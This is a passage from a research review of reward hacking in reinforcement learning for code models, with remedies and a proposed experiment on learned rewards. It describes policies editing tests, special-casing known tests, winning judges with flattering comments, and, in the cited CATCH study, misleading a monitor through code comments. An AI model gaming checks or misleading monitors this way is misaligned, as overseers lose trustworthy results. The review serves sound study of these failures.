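The table compares a test-based reward with a learned reward that takes only the task and the program as input. "Observed" means a policy did this during or after training, and "inferred" means the conclusion follows from how the reward works.

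| Route to a high score | Test-based reward | Learned code reward |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the tests | Works if the policy can edit them (observed) | No tests to change (inferred) |
| Special-casing a known test | Works (observed) | No direct benefit (inferred) |
| Copying an existing fix | Works (observed) | Should also work, since the code is correct (inferred) |
| Submitting a short, invalid patch | Fails (inferred) | Worked in SWE-World, where the reward model also read the tests (observed) |
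| Submitting code that doesn't parse | Fails (observed) | A judge often approves it, but no policy is known to have learned this (inferred) |
| Adding flattering comments or longer names | No effect (inferred) | Sways judges on fixed programs, so a policy could learn it (inferred) |

A learned reward only partly protects against special-casing. If some special-cased programs in its training data passed their tests, it may have learned to give such programs high scores.

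Developers can block many attacks on tests by restricting access. *Maco-RL* describes removing old fixes and leftover copies from the environment and restoring the protected test files before scoring. Restricting access can't protect a learned reward in the same way, because the reward has to read the program the policy submits.

### A case where checking the text worked better

A reward's usefulness depends on more than its resistance to gaming. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that starts with a masked program and fills it in over many steps, instead of writing it from left to right. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which static checking saved time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with five of the rewards they tried. A problem counts as solved only if all three sampled programs pass every test.

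| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Static check (Pylint score) | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Code can be extracted from the answer | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Code parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to sparse test rewards. They trained on difficult problems, and the test reward stayed near zero. If one attempt in 100 earns any test reward, about 90% of groups of ten attempts contain no success and so produce no update. Pylint gives each program a score out of ten, so it can still rank the failed attempts.

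Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they revealed a random quarter of the reference solution's tokens during training, which makes success more likely, the policy trained on tests reached 68.1% on HumanEval, slightly better than static checking without hints. But revealing a random half of the tokens brought the score back down to 54.5%, so the effect isn't consistent.

Sparse rewards probably aren't the whole explanation. A policy rewarded only for giving answers from which code could be extracted scored 65.2% on HumanEval, solving three fewer problems than the policy trained with Pylint. That reward contains almost no information about correctness, and the policy soon earned it nearly every time. When Ouyang and colleagues added the test reward to the static, parsing and extraction checks, the resulting policy scored 54.1%. If the tests had simply been uninformative,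 the other checks should have kept the score higher. Training on tests may therefore have made this policy worse, but the comparison doesn't include its score before training. The differences may also partly reflect chance, since each policy was trained with a single random seed.

The advantage was much smaller for a second diffusion model, Dream-Coder. Static checking beat tests by 1.8 points on HumanEval and was within half a point of them on the other two benchmarks. Unlike the quality reward in REAL, static checking didn't lead to empty programs. One reason may be that Ouyang and colleagues ran Pylint only on code they could extract and parse. They also trained for a single pass through the data with a KL penalty, which gave the policy less chance to find a trivial program that Pylint would rate highly.

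## What keeps a learned reward accurate during training?

Several methods slow a learned reward's loss of accuracy during training, but most of the evidence for them comes from chat, medicine and summarisation. The methods with the best results on code mostly go back to running tests, which the learned reward was meant to replace.

### Labelling what the policy could come to write

A developer who corrects a reward model with labels on the starting policy's programs will mostly miss the programs that the policy rarely writes and the reward model overrates, like program C in the three-program example.

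Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work out which outputs to label instead. In their procedure, the developer draws outputs from some distribution ρ, obtains true rewards for them, corrects the proxy reward, and trains the policy on the corrected version. Let h be the true reward, r the corrected one and k the optimisation pressure. If training reaches the exponential tilt, then

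regret ≤ (k/2) · W · (variance of h − r over ρ)

Regret is how much lower the true reward minus the KL penalty is than it would be after training on h itself. W measures how badly ρ covers the policies that training might produce. It is the largest factor by which a policy trained on any blend of r and h produces some output more often than ρ does. If W is large, a small error on the labelled sample doesn't guarantee low regret.

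The developer doesn't know h, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward within a set distance of the current proxy. For each output, they take the highest probability that training on any of these rewards could give it. Rescaling these ceilings to add up to 1 gives the envelope distribution, which minimises W in the worst case. If p is an output's probability after training on the uncorrected proxy, its ceiling is

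p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−kσ)), where σ = min{M / √(p(1 − p)), S}

M limits the standard deviation of the proxy's assumed error, and S limits the error's range.

In the three-program example at k = 160, M = 0.3 and S = 0.6 are wide enough to include the reward's actual errors. For each of the three programs, training on some reward in that range could make the policy write that program almost every time, so the envelope draws each a third of the time. W is then 3. With labels from the starting policy, the worst case is 50, because that policy writes C only 2% of the time. Twelve labels from the envelope have a 99% chance of including C, compared with 22% for twelve from the starting policy.

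One way to sample from the envelope is to train a policy on the uncorrected proxy, draw outputs from it, and keep each one with probability equal to its ceiling divided by p · e^(kS). Rarer outputs are more likely to be kept, but when kS is large, this can reject almost everything. The alternative is to train on the proxy plus a bonus for rare outputs, equal to (1/k) · log(ceiling / p), which produces the envelope directly.

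Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how many fewer labels the envelope needs in a simple case. The starting policy writes one good output with probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among K bad ones. The proxy scores every bad output above the good one, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. With K = 100 and ε = 1%, finding all the bad outputs by sampling from the starting policy takes about 52,000 labels on average. With the envelope, about 1,540 labels are enough to find them all with 95% probability, provided the optimisation pressure is high enough. Any sampling distribution needs at least roughly K log K labels, and the number the envelope needs grows at about that rate. A real reward model would need fewer labels if each correction carried over to similar programs.

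The method was tested on clinical notes and trivia questions, but not on code. For the notes, a 4-billion-parameter model summarised doctor-patient conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight notes with reference scores from another language model, not from physicians. The table shows the results after 128 training updates.

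| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with notes from the starting policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In the trivia task, the user suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% after. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from the starting model left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. Each question had only two possible answers, so Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimised policy exactly instead of training one.

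### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

A simpler method is to train a policy on the flawed reward and label whatever it writes, without the envelope's reweighting. On the clinical notes, this worked about as well. After 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes contained severe fabrications when the labelled notes came from the starting policy, compared with 4 when the envelope chose them and 1 when they came from the policy trained on the flawed reward. The last two methods each labelled 24 notes, 17 of which were the same.

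They would probably behave alike for code too. Any one program of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so the formula keeps nearly all such programs equally often unless S is very large. The envelope helps more when the proxy overrates several bad outputs by different amounts. In a simulation, Dandapanthula and colleagues gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The policy trained on those scores mostly wrote the one scored 8, so labelling its outputs corrected only that mistake and left the regret above 3.4. With 64 envelope labels, the regret fell below 0.2.

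Repeating the cycle could uncover such mistakes one after another. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this on everyday instructions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a small, 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, they labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it.

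Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked far better than the other ways of combining labels. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also safer, because a policy that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover, even though a new reward model can give its bad behaviour a lower score.

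With code, tests could supply the labels for each round. Those labels would cover programs that the reward mistakenly encourages. CodeScaler's training pairs did not target such programs.

R2M is meant to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) let the reward model use the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes text. They also update a small part of the reward model after each policy update. For each prompt, they treat the response with the highest score as better than the one with the lowest, and train on that pair. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

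R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate on a chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%, and a smaller policy's win rate on forum-post summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. Giving the reward model the hidden states without updating it produced worse policies than ordinary training.

These gains are substantial, but R2M has no external check on its scores during training. If program C has the highest score in its group, the update trains the reward model to rank C first, even if C is wrong, and the extra loss term can increase its lead. The accuracy figures come from a fixed set of held-out preference data, so they don't show whether the reward model got better at judging the trained policy's own responses. Huang, Xia and colleagues didn't test R2M on code.

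Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) used the same model as both policy and judge for code in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on test results from 311 simple Python problems. In one run, they also taught it to pick the better of two programs and to repair programs that had failed.

The extra training didn't help the model write code. After five rounds, it solved 77.1% of HumanEval problems, while the starting model and the model trained without the extra training both solved 79.6%. Its KL divergence from the starting model was about 34 times that of the model trained without the extra training. One round later, its success rate on the training problems peaked at 69.6%, but its HumanEval score was only 77.4%.

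Batjargal and Tomuro never used the model's judgements as a reward, so their experiment doesn't test whether retraining keeps a learned reward accurate. It does give a tentative reason to keep the judge's weights separate from the policy's. The reason is tentative because the extra training weighted repair 20 times as heavily as judging, and each condition had only one main run.

### Changing the reward from step to step

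A policy can learn a shortcut more easily if the shortcut is rewarded at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies to rewards in which a judge checks a response against a list of criteria and the score is the weighted share that the response meets. It removes a random part of the list at each training step, so that shortcuts are rewarded less regularly. It removes the same criteria for all responses to a prompt, so that GRPO still compares responses scored on the same list.

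Randomly dropping criteria makes the training signal noisier for an advantage that rests on one criterion than for an equal advantage spread across several, which should slow the policy in learning the narrow one. Suppose one response leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points. The first lead is always either 0 or 5, so its standard deviation is 2.5, compared with 1.1 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

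GPT-4o mini, the proxy judge, set the reward for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising and reached 72%. The table compares this run with dropout runs and with a second set of runs on science questions. "Wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepted and the gold judge rejected.

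| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Mean gold score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout mainly reduced the decline after the peak and barely changed the peak. On the science questions, the gold score fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped and by 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who stopped the medical run at its peak would have done about as well without dropout.

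Some criteria are near-duplicates, so when one is removed, the model can still earn reward for a shortcut through another. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which raised the gold scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

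Nobody has tested Rubric Dropout on code yet. It can't be applied to CodeScaler or SWE-RM, which produce a single score with no criteria to remove, but it could work with the checklists that Raghavendra and colleagues use to score patches. However, a patch may not work at all unless it meets one particular criterion, and on training steps that drop that criterion, the policy is rewarded only for meeting less important ones.

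### Limiting the pressure

Another approach is to leave the reward unchanged and keep the policy from over-optimising it, usually with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this worked no better than stopping early. On code, Zhu and colleagues found that a small penalty stabilised training with CodeScaler. In Batjargal and Tomuro's experiment, the run that trained the judge drifted much further despite its larger penalty coefficient. They applied the penalty only to the GRPO updates, so it didn't directly restrain the extra training. A KL penalty can also fail because it limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, whatever the direction, and so holds back real improvement as well as gaming.

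Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with one on the steepness of the reward. If J is the policy's average proxy reward, they maximise

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the policy's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy would change the reward sharply. They argue that true quality changes gradually between similar outputs, so a sharp peak in the proxy is probably a mistake. In one run on school mathematics with a language model as the judge, the gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed, and the penalty prevented the collapse. Their method also beat a KL penalty when the reward came from a reward model or from fixed rules.

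The assumption about gradual change is doubtful for code. Removing `set` from `second_a` changes only a few characters but makes the program wrong, so a reward that tracked correctness would have to change sharply. The argument could still hold if "similar" meant similar behaviour instead of similar text. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments covered summaries and mathematics, not programming. They also acknowledge that the penalty may not keep a policy out of regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. A steady bias towards longer code, like CodeScaler's, might create such a region.

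Early stopping uses the gold reward to decide when to end training. In Yang and colleagues' runs without dropout, stopping at the peak would have kept a gold score of 67.5% on the science questions, compared with an average of 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. No other remedy in their experiments made as large a difference. But early stopping can't improve the policy beyond its peak, and noise in the gold measure can lead to the wrong checkpoint being chosen.

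Small benchmarks make that second problem worse. When Batjargal and Tomuro trained on tests alone, HumanEval accuracy rose from 79.6% to 81.6% after four rounds and fell back to 79.6% after the fifth. HumanEval has 164 problems, so that change is only about three problems, and the best checkpoint may have scored higher by chance. To avoid this, a developer can choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report the result on another.

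An ensemble scores each program with several reward models and treats the result as less reliable the more their scores differ. Suppose three reward models score a correct program 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, and a wrong one 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. The averages are 0.680 and 0.683, so averaging puts the wrong program slightly ahead. Using the lowest score puts the correct program far ahead, at 0.66 against 0.30. A milder version takes the average and subtracts a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores.

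Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds by taking either their average or their lowest score, and a little over-optimisation remained either way. An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. This is a serious weakness for code, because the members would probably learn from the same test results and have the same gaps. Taking the lowest score can also penalise a correct program that solves the task in an unusual way.

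### Bringing tests back

A developer with tests for some tasks can run them on a sample of the policy's programs during training. In CodeScaler's 650-step run, the policy wrote 1,024 programs per step, so a 5% sample would be about 51. If 1% of the policy's programs exploited some flaw in the reward, one step's sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and five steps' samples would have a 92% chance. The developer could use the results to decide when to stop training or as labels for retraining the reward. This testing catches a flaw only if the policy has already begun to exploit it and the resulting programs fail the tests.

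A gate goes further by running every program and counting the learned score only if the program passes. SWE-RM's hybrid reward keeps the learned score for failing attempts, but Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, remove it completely. Their learned reward rates the reasoning that a policy writes before its program. The total is

reward = format + tests + (tests × reasoning)

where "format" is 1 if the response has the required layout, "tests" is 1 if the program passes every test, and "reasoning" lies between 0 and 1. A wrong program gets at most 1, however polished its reasoning, while a correct one in the required layout gets between 2 and 3.

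A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on about 24,000 coding problems improved its average benchmark score from 50.4% to 58.5% with the gated reward, which adds the reasoning score only for correct programs. With the format and test rewards alone, it reached 54.9%. When the reasoning score was added for all programs, including wrong ones, that score approached its maximum within 50 steps while performance on coding problems stagnated. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict gate over the first 500 steps.

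The gate worked even though the learned reward was weak. On 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning, the learned reward picked the better one only 62.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With the gate, reasoning that only sounded good could raise the policy's reward only if the program also worked. But the learned score adds nothing when every program in a group fails, so this method loses one of the main attractions of a learned reward.

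For tasks without tests, a model can write tests for a computer to run. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the ReasonFlux-Coder models to write both programs and tests. If all the correct programs in a group pass a generated test, the test gains a point for each wrong program it rejects. Otherwise, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. This discourages tests so easy that every program passes.

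They also derive when a set of generated tests ranks programs correctly. Let a be the probability that a test is correct, b the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and c the probability that it passes an incorrect one. Define

μ = a(1 − b) − (1 − a)c

If μ is positive, the chance that a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows, and is at least roughly 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). In one of their experiments, b was 36.5% and c was 9.1%. If 80% of the tests were correct, μ would be about 0.49, and this lower bound would reach 95% with about 100 tests. The formula assumes that the tests' mistakes are independent, but if the test writer never thinks of repeated values, even a thousand tests won't reject `second_b`.

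Wang, Yang and colleagues then used tests written by ReasonFlux-Coder-4B as the only reward for a 14-billion-parameter policy. After 150 steps, the policy's gains in writing programs, writing tests and selecting among programs were comparable to those of a policy trained on labelled tests. This is direct evidence from code, but ReasonFlux-Coder-4B had learned from about 4,500 problems with trusted tests. The run was also short, so the policy had little time to learn to exploit weaknesses in the generated tests.

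*Code-A1* (2026) trains a code model and a test model with opposing objectives, so that the tests adapt as the code model changes. This should help against blind spots, as long as the test model doesn't earn reward by writing tests that correct programs fail.

### What each remedy costs

The table lists the costs beyond ordinary training with a learned reward.

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Labels or test runs | Other costs |
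|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope sampling | Clinical notes, trivia | 8 notes; 256 trivia answers | Usually a first training run on the flawed reward |
| Repeated retraining | Everyday instructions | Pairs for 1,000 instructions per round | A new reward model and policy run each round |
| R2M | Chat, summaries | None | A small reward-model update at every step |
| Rubric Dropout | Medical and science questions | None | None, if the reward already uses a rubric |
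| KL penalty | Code and other tasks | None | A second copy of the policy |
| Gradient penalty | Summaries, mathematics | None | Extra gradient calculations |
| Early stopping | Medical and science questions; code with a test-based reward | A gold evaluation at each checkpoint | Any gains from longer training |
| Ensemble | Everyday instructions | None | Scores from several reward models |
| Gate | Code | Every program | A reward model as well as tests |
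| Generated tests | Code | Every program, on several tests | Training and running a test writer |

CodeScaler's 650-step run involved 666,000 programs. In a run of that size, four rounds of retraining with two programs for each of 1,000 tasks would require 8,000 executions, or 1.2% of the total. Checking one program for each of 500 problems every 50 steps would add 6,500. A gate would require executing all 666,000 programs. Generated tests would too, and with 16 tests per program, that makes about 10.7 million separate checks.

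*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* reports that rewards that avoid execution often cost less than running tests. For short programs, however, even the higher cost of running tests may be affordable. Yang and colleagues' gold judge cost 20 times as much as their proxy judge, so checking rewards can be relatively cheaper for code than for medical advice.

For large repositories and tasks without tests, it is hard to get a trustworthy result at all. A developer could retrain the reward model on the tasks that have tests and use it to score the others. This would keep executions to a small share of the total, but it works only if the policy exploits the same reward-model mistakes on both kinds of task.

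## What would a direct test measure, and has anyone run one?

A direct test would measure how well a learned reward ranks the trained policy's own programs at several points during training. Zhu and colleagues came close with CodeScaler, tracking its score and the policy's pass rate together for 650 steps. But none of the CodeScaler, AceCodeRM, SWE-RM, R4P, SWE-World or Dockerless papers reports how the reward's AUROC changed during training.

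### The experiment

The experiment starts with a learned code reward whose weights stay frozen, so that any change in its accuracy must come from the programs it scores. Researchers train a policy on this reward and save a checkpoint every 50 steps, including one before training starts. Each checkpoint then writes, say, 16 programs for each of 500 tasks. The researchers score every program with the reward, run it on hidden tests, and plot four numbers against the training step:

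- the proxy reward, which is the average learned score
- the pass rate on the hidden tests, which is the gold reward
- AUROC within each task, averaged over the tasks that have both correct and wrong programs
- KL divergence from the starting policy

With 14 checkpoints over 650 steps, this takes 112,000 extra programs, about a sixth of the number that CodeScaler's long run wrote during training.

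The hidden tests have to be stricter than the tests used to label the reward's training data, or both could miss the same mistakes. When EvalPlus gave the HumanEval problems 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, according to Kadam.

Some of the 500 tasks should come from the training set, because the policy has had the most practice at raising its score there. Others should be outside the training set and newer than the policy's pretraining data, to show whether the policy has improved in general. Kadam used GRPO to train a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on a mix of test results and code analysis. With four attempts per problem, the trained model scored 88.3% on the older HumanEval+ problems and the untrained one 94.0%. On contest problems published after the model's training data ended, the scores were 28.1% and 29.1%, too close to tell apart. A researcher using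 only the older problems would have concluded that training clearly harmed the model.

The control is a second policy that starts from the same weights and trains on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but gets its reward from tests. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes a run that could serve as a model for this control. It evaluates 19 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on tests, from step 0 to step 1,950, and counts a program as correct only if it passes both the original tests and the ones EvalPlus added. Of six candidate checkpoints, step 1,500 did best on HumanEval+, but step 1,950 had the best average over two benchmarks, so the best checkpoint depended on the benchmark even with a test-based reward.

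Researchers should compare the two policies at the same step, not only at their best checkpoints. In Batjargal and Tomuro's two main runs, the best checkpoint came after four rounds of training in one and a single round in the other, so comparing those two would match a longer-trained policy with one that had barely started training.

Training also has to continue well past the peak in pass rate, or the experiment can't show a decline. Many projects have no reason to do this, since they want a good model. *RLPF* (2026), which rewards programs for running fast, keeps the checkpoint with the highest smoothed reward, near step 1,552, after which the reward declined mildly. That rule is sensible when the reward comes from running the code, but a learned reward may keep rising long after the pass rate has started to fall, so the same rule could select one of the worst checkpoints.

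### Reading the curves

The table gives four patterns that the experiment could produce.

| Proxy reward | Pass rate | AUROC on the policy's programs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Holds | The reward still works at this level of optimisation pressure |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Training still helps, but the reward separates the policy's programs less well |
| Rises | Falls | Usually falls | Over-optimisation |
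| Often falls | Falls | Hard to interpret | Training collapse |

Even if both the ranking and the pass rate hold, the result applies only up to the KL divergence the run reached. A reward that still tracks test results at a KL of 5 could stop doing so at 50.

If the ranking gets worse while the pass rate rises, the policy may be in the same position as in the three-program example at k = 20. Stopping the run there would leave the main question open, because the pass rate might keep rising, level off or fall.

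The clearest sign of failure is a proxy that rises while the pass rate falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports this pattern for a flawed verifier. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pattern held for all five random seeds. However, the starting model already exploited the verifier in 56.2% of its responses, so training only had to reinforce existing behaviour. A direct test of a learned reward should start with a policy that doesn't already exploit it, because part of the question is whether training would lead the policy to do so at all.

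To detect training collapse, a test would also need to measure the policy's entropy, which shows how varied its outputs still are. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes policies trained with their own certainty as the reward instead of test results, then trained from saved checkpoints with ordinary GRPO for 40 more steps. One policy, restarted from step 50, reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as the 15.4% from using GRPO throughout. Later checkpoints did much worse and did not recover. Their entropy had collapsed, so the programs in a group were too alike for GRPO to learn from the differences.

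Adding the same kind of restart would make the direct test more useful. If brief training on test results restores the pass rate, the policy had probably learned a bad habit that it could unlearn. If it doesn't, the policy's outputs may no longer be varied enough for it to learn anything.

The control helps interpret all four patterns. If its pass rate falls at the same time, the fault probably lies in the training setup rather than the learned reward.

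### Harder pairs or an exploited reward?

AUROC can fall even if the policy has not exploited the reward, because as the policy improves, more of its wrong programs are near misses. The policy also starts to solve some tasks every time. Those tasks then have no wrong programs, so they drop out of the average, leaving the harder tasks in it.

A fixed comparison set can separate this effect from exploitation. Before training, researchers collect correct and wrong programs for the same tasks from several models, label them with the hidden tests, and record how often the reward scores the correct program above the wrong one for each kind of pair. These results show what AUROC to expect for pairs of a given difficulty. The reward is frozen in the direct test, so its AUROC on the fixed set stays the same at every checkpoint. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses a frozen bank of labelled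 repairs in a related way, to compare differently trained verifiers on the same repairs.

Suppose the reward correctly orders 95% of easy pairs in the fixed set and 70% of pairs that contain a near miss. The table compares a starting policy with two invented trained policies, X and Y.

| Policy | Share of pairs with a near miss | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on near misses | AUROC | AUROC expected from the fixed set |
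|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 95% | 70% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| X | 75% | 95% | 70% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Y | 25% | 82% | 59% | 0.76 | 0.89 |

AUROC falls to 0.76 for both policies. For X, the fall comes entirely from harder pairs, and the reward is as accurate as before on each kind of pair. For Y, the pairs are no harder by this measure, but the reward makes more mistakes on both kinds.

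Y's result looks like exploitation, though the policy's style could also have drifted away from the programs the reward model was trained on. The control can help distinguish the two. If the reward model ranks the control's programs just as inaccurately, the problem probably comes from training in general, since the control wasn't trained to maximise the reward. If it ranks only Y's programs inaccurately, exploitation is more likely, and the next step is to read the incorrect programs with the highest scores.

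The fixed set should use the same kind of tasks as the training run. In experiments outside code, Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the training prompts predicted training results much better than its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with those results.

### How precise the test has to be

Suppose researchers check 400 independent pairs, each with a correct and a wrong program for a different task, and the reward orders 88% of them correctly, close to the AUROC that Zhu and colleagues report for CodeScaler. The standard error is

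√(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 85% to 91%. For the difference between two checkpoints measured on separate samples, the standard error is 2.3 points. A fall of less than about 4.5 points could then be chance. Reliably detecting a fall of 5 points would take roughly 660 independent pairs per checkpoint, and a fall of 2 points would take more than 4,000.

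Pairs from the same task are not independent, so the real error is larger. Four correct and four wrong programs for one task make 16 pairs, but if the reward badly overrates one of the wrong programs, four of those pairs go wrong together. If each task supplies m pairs and their results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 tasks, 16 pairs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is about 2.3, so the standard error is 3.8 points instead of 1.6. The 400 pairs carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. Adding tasks therefore reduces the standard error much more than adding programs per task. Researchers can get a confidence interval that accounts for the correlation by resampling whole tasks instead of single pairs.

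Using the same tasks at every checkpoint also reduces uncertainty if the results are correlated, as Jarmak (2026) illustrates in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* by analysing the differences between two systems task by task. If the correlation between two checkpoints is 0.5, the standard error of their difference falls from 2.3 points to 1.6. Paired estimates from a small benchmark can still be imprecise. Kadam's paired comparisons of pass rates on 155 contest problems had 95% intervals of about ±6 points.

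Adding tasks doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, so the experiment needs several seeds. If rises and falls were equally likely, three runs would all show a fall 12.5% of the time, and five runs would do so about 3% of the time. The matching results across five seeds in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* are therefore fairly strong evidence of a real effect in that setup.

### What the largest review found

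Kadam's review found no well-documented study, in a search that ran to October 2026, that used a reward model such as Themis as a training reward and then measured readability or maintainability with independent instruments. Of the 124 studies that trained a model, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality the training wasn't meant to improve.

The review excluded studies that measured quality only as correctness or successful compilation, so it could have missed an experiment on correctness. Kadam also couldn't obtain the full text of 687 of the 1,777 papers sought. The review is therefore good evidence of a gap in research on readability and maintainability, but weak evidence about whether anyone has run the checkpoint experiment with hidden tests.

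Research on security is a little further along. Kadam describes SecCoderX, which trains a policy with GRPO against a learned model that detects vulnerabilities. SecCoderX raised the share of safe programs by 11% to 16% over the untrained model. But none of the security studies in Kadam's tables of training methods, including SecCoderX, reports how training affected readability or running time.

CATCH, another experiment that Kadam cites, is closer to the question of ranking. In it, a policy learned to mislead a monitor by putting comments in its code, which made the monitor less protective. This is evidence that training can teach a policy to write the kind of misleading comments that sway judges on fixed programs, although a monitor isn't the same as a reward that predicts test results.

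One of Kadam's own experiments illustrates why the instruments have to be independent of the reward. The experiment used GRPO to train two Gemma models, rewarding code that passed tests without triggering analyser warnings. The trained models' code had about a third fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than the untrained models' code, with four attempts per problem in both cases. Those counts came partly from the same analysers as the reward. Human raters scored the trained models' code only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error of 0.26.

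A readability experiment would also have no gold reward as dependable as a test suite. The two main raters in Kadam's study agreed only moderately. Language-model judges are cheaper, but in one study that Kadam cites, a judge's readability scores for Python had a correlation of 0.02 with human ratings. Correctness is therefore a better target for a first experiment.

### Screening rewards before training

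A full training run is expensive, so it would help to rule out bad rewards first. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* does this for rewards based on tests and running time. Its simulator computes each reward exactly as training would, but it uses human solutions to contest problems instead of a policy's programs. The running times were recorded earlier. The simulator then plots the simulated pass rate against the quality of the sampled solutions to check whether better solutions get better rewards.

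The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards that passed the screen. They compared each reward's simulator results with how often the trained model wrote a correct program that ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions. The rank correlations are below.

| Simulator measure | Correlation with the result after training |
|---|---|
| Distance of the curve from a straight diagonal | −0.83 |
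| How consistently the curve rises | 0.79 |
| How steeply the curve rises | 0.72 |
| Noise in the curve | 0.00 |

A reward that rose steadily with quality therefore tended to train a better policy. The reported significance levels imply about 18 training runs, so the correlations are convincing, but the ranking of the top three measures may not be. The correlations also apply only to rewards that already looked reasonable, because the simulator had removed the worst ones.

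Even so, some bad rewards passed the screen. One family of them set time limits relative to the speed of human solutions. It produced more fast programs, but the share of correct programs of any speed fell by 17% to 27%.

The same method could screen a learned reward. Researchers would use the reward to score a varied collection of human-written programs, then check whether the score rises steadily with the share of hidden tests passed. This would expose a reward that gives nearly the same score to every program above a certain quality, or one that can't rank incorrect programs by how many tests they pass.

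Screening a reward on human-written contest programs probably wouldn't reveal whether a policy can exploit it. People wrote those programs to solve problems, and they made ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting about repeated values. They had no reason to wrap a wrong method in elaborate error handling or lengthen their variable names, because no learned reward was scoring them. If the collection contains no such programs, a reward that overrates them gets the same screening results as one that doesn't. A larger collection of human programs wouldn't help much, since only training on the reward would make the missing programs common.

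Researchers could fill part of this gap by briefly training a small policy on the candidate reward and adding its programs to the collection. That would catch weaknesses that a policy finds quickly, but detecting those that take hundreds of small steps to reach, such as a slow drift towards longer code, would require a long run with saved checkpoints.
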